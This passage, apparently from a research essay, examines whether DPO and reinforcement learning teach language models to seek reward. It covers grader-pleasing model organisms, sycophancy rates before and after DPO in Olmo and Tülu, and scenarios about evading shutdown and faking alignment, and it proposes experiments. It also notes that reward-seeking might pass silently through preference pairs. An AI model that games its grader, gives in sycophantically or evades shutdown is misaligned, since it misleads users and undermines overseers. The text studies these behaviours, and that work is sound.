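The documents didn't mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why gpt-oss-120b became so sensitive to a grader's preferences about loops. Redwood Research had separately noticed that this model learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did and reasoned about it more openly.

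The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family. It might have occurred because later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, although Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and found none that accounted for it. They also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the test worked reliably. For a new model, a gap of zero could therefore mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents.

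### Organisms made without reinforcement learning

To check that the test could identify the right authority, Højmark and colleagues used supervised training alone to make three versions of gpt-oss-120b, meant to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. They put the model in a workspace with documents recording each authority's wishes and told it to serve one of them. They used another model to select only the runs that ended in the action this authority wanted. They then had gpt-oss-120b rewrite its reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the authority appeared as its own goal instead of an order, and trained it to imitate the edited runs.

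On short Python problems, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader by 81 points when users wanted the opposite. The other two models also favored the authorities they were trained to please on these problems. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because its training had to overcome the original model's existing preference for the grader.

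This success seems at odds with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that supervised training didn't generalize. The training examples probably explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues removed the planning from their answers, so imitation taught a list of quirks. Højmark and colleagues' examples included reasoning about what the authority wanted, and the answer depended on documents in the workspace, so a model could imitate them well only by finding out the authority's wishes and following them.

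Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that a model needs a computed reward in its updates to become sensitive to its grader. Supervised training produced a large grader gap with no numerical reward for the model's actions. DPO taught another model to exploit planted beliefs about reward models, including beliefs left out of its preference pairs. But in both studies, automatic judges selected the training examples, and the researchers already knew which disposition they wanted.

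With reinforcement learning, the grader gap grew without anyone writing examples of grader-pleasing behavior. This happened in the o3 run, which was meant to improve capabilities, and in Redwood Research's models, which were rewarded for passing tests. The two organisms were trained on deliberate examples of that behavior, so neither shows that ordinary preference pairs would have the same effect.

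### Open models before and after DPO

Nobody seems to have measured the grader gap of a normally trained model immediately before and after its DPO stage. However, several groups have tracked related behavior, mostly sycophancy, through the training stages of open models.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tests whether a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% after DPO, and the rate then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. This increase does not by itself show that DPO taught the model to seek approval.

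The data suggest a less interesting cause, which is the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the strong-over-weak pairs, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training a model to imitate the chosen responses raised its rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods, including KTO and IPO, raised it at least as much as DPO.

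The model seems to have picked up a disposition from the difference between two writers, even though neither was displaying it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also failed to trace the effect to particular examples. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe rated highest reduced the behavior only slightly. If a tendency to give in can spread this way, reward-seeking might too. Though nobody has tested this, a developer who used a strong reward-seeking model to write the chosen responses and a weak model to write the rejected ones could pass on reward-seeking even if no example looked suspicious.

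DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*, the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a mixture of models with GPT as the judge. Replacing the responses with the two Qwen models' answers to the same prompts more than doubled it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models and found that preference training increased it in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. They argue that pretraining and supervised training deserve most of the blame. Their figures for the two models trained with DPO were:

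| Test | Olmo 3 7B, before and after DPO | Tülu 3 8B, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

The test in the first row is similar to the one on which Olmo 3 went from 12% to 32%, but the increase is only about three points. Yang and colleagues asked mathematical and medical questions, then raised up to four increasingly forceful objections. The supervised model already gave in most of the time. The measured effect of the same training stage can therefore vary greatly with how a test pushes the model.

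Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give another reason for caution with such rates. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how much weight it gives the user's claim and how firmly it held the answer. In their experiments, later training made models' answers two to twenty times firmer, measured by the gap in log-probability between the first and second choices. A model could therefore change its answer less often while giving the claim the same weight. They also found that models already often gave in to a bare objection after supervised training. DPO then reduced this in Tülu 3, but in Olmo 2 it increased at every stage. A model's coding habits could also become firmer during DPO, so comparisons of grader gaps before and after DPO should use log-odds and start from each checkpoint's usual style.

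*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined behavior closer to the worry about hidden goals. It tested the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 on 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned and similar conduct. A judge marked 25.0% of the responses as showing such reasoning after supervised training and 38.2% after DPO. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%.

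The increase at the DPO stage is suggestive but uncertain. Between the two checkpoints, 18 scenarios went from acceptable to problematic and 8 went the other way. If DPO had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The two judges used in the study agreed on only 69% of verdicts on average. A model can also write about avoiding shutdown because the scenario raises the subject, without any belief about how a grader will score the answer.

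### The missing experiment

Olmo 3 suits a direct test because its developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they also released six 7-billion-parameter models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Researchers could apply Højmark and colleagues' method to each. If DPO teaches reward-seeking, the gap should grow from the supervised checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint when the grader is one of the two authorities, and grow much less when it isn't. The models that skipped DPO would show whether reinforcement learning can produce the gap on its own.

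The documents would need to be changed so that the developer is the Allen Institute for AI instead of OpenAI and the grader is a judge that compares two responses, since DPO did not use a program that runs unit tests. The tasks should include ordinary conversation as well as code. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may attend to its grader mainly in situations like those it was trained in, and for a chat model the relevant features might be bullet points or the length of an answer.

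A small model might also fail to absorb or use the documents. To rule this out, researchers could first train the supervised Olmo checkpoint to please a grader and confirm that the test detects it. They would also need many samples. With 300 responses from each copy and a feature that appears about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap from one checkpoint to the other is roughly 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 responses per copy, without counting variation between fine-tuning runs.

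A larger gap after DPO wouldn't show that the comparisons caused it. To test that, researchers could start from the supervised checkpoint and compare ordinary DPO with imitation of the chosen responses and with DPO on shuffled labels, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did. They could also train one model on Olmo 3's strong-over-weak pairs and another on its GPT-judged pairs. If only the strong-over-weak pairs increased the gap, the likely cause would be a difference between the two Qwen models, since no judge compared their responses. Researchers could also have a judge compare the model's own responses over several rounds, the setting in which Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate its users.

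Sheshadri and colleagues' model and data are public, so others could measure the model's grader gap directly, then repeat the training without the instruction to seek a high score. The model would still read about the biases, but it would write all its answers normally, and the labels would favor whichever answer exploited more of them. If DPO on those pairs also increased exploitation of the held-out biases, the model would have learned to use its beliefs about the grader without being asked to please it.
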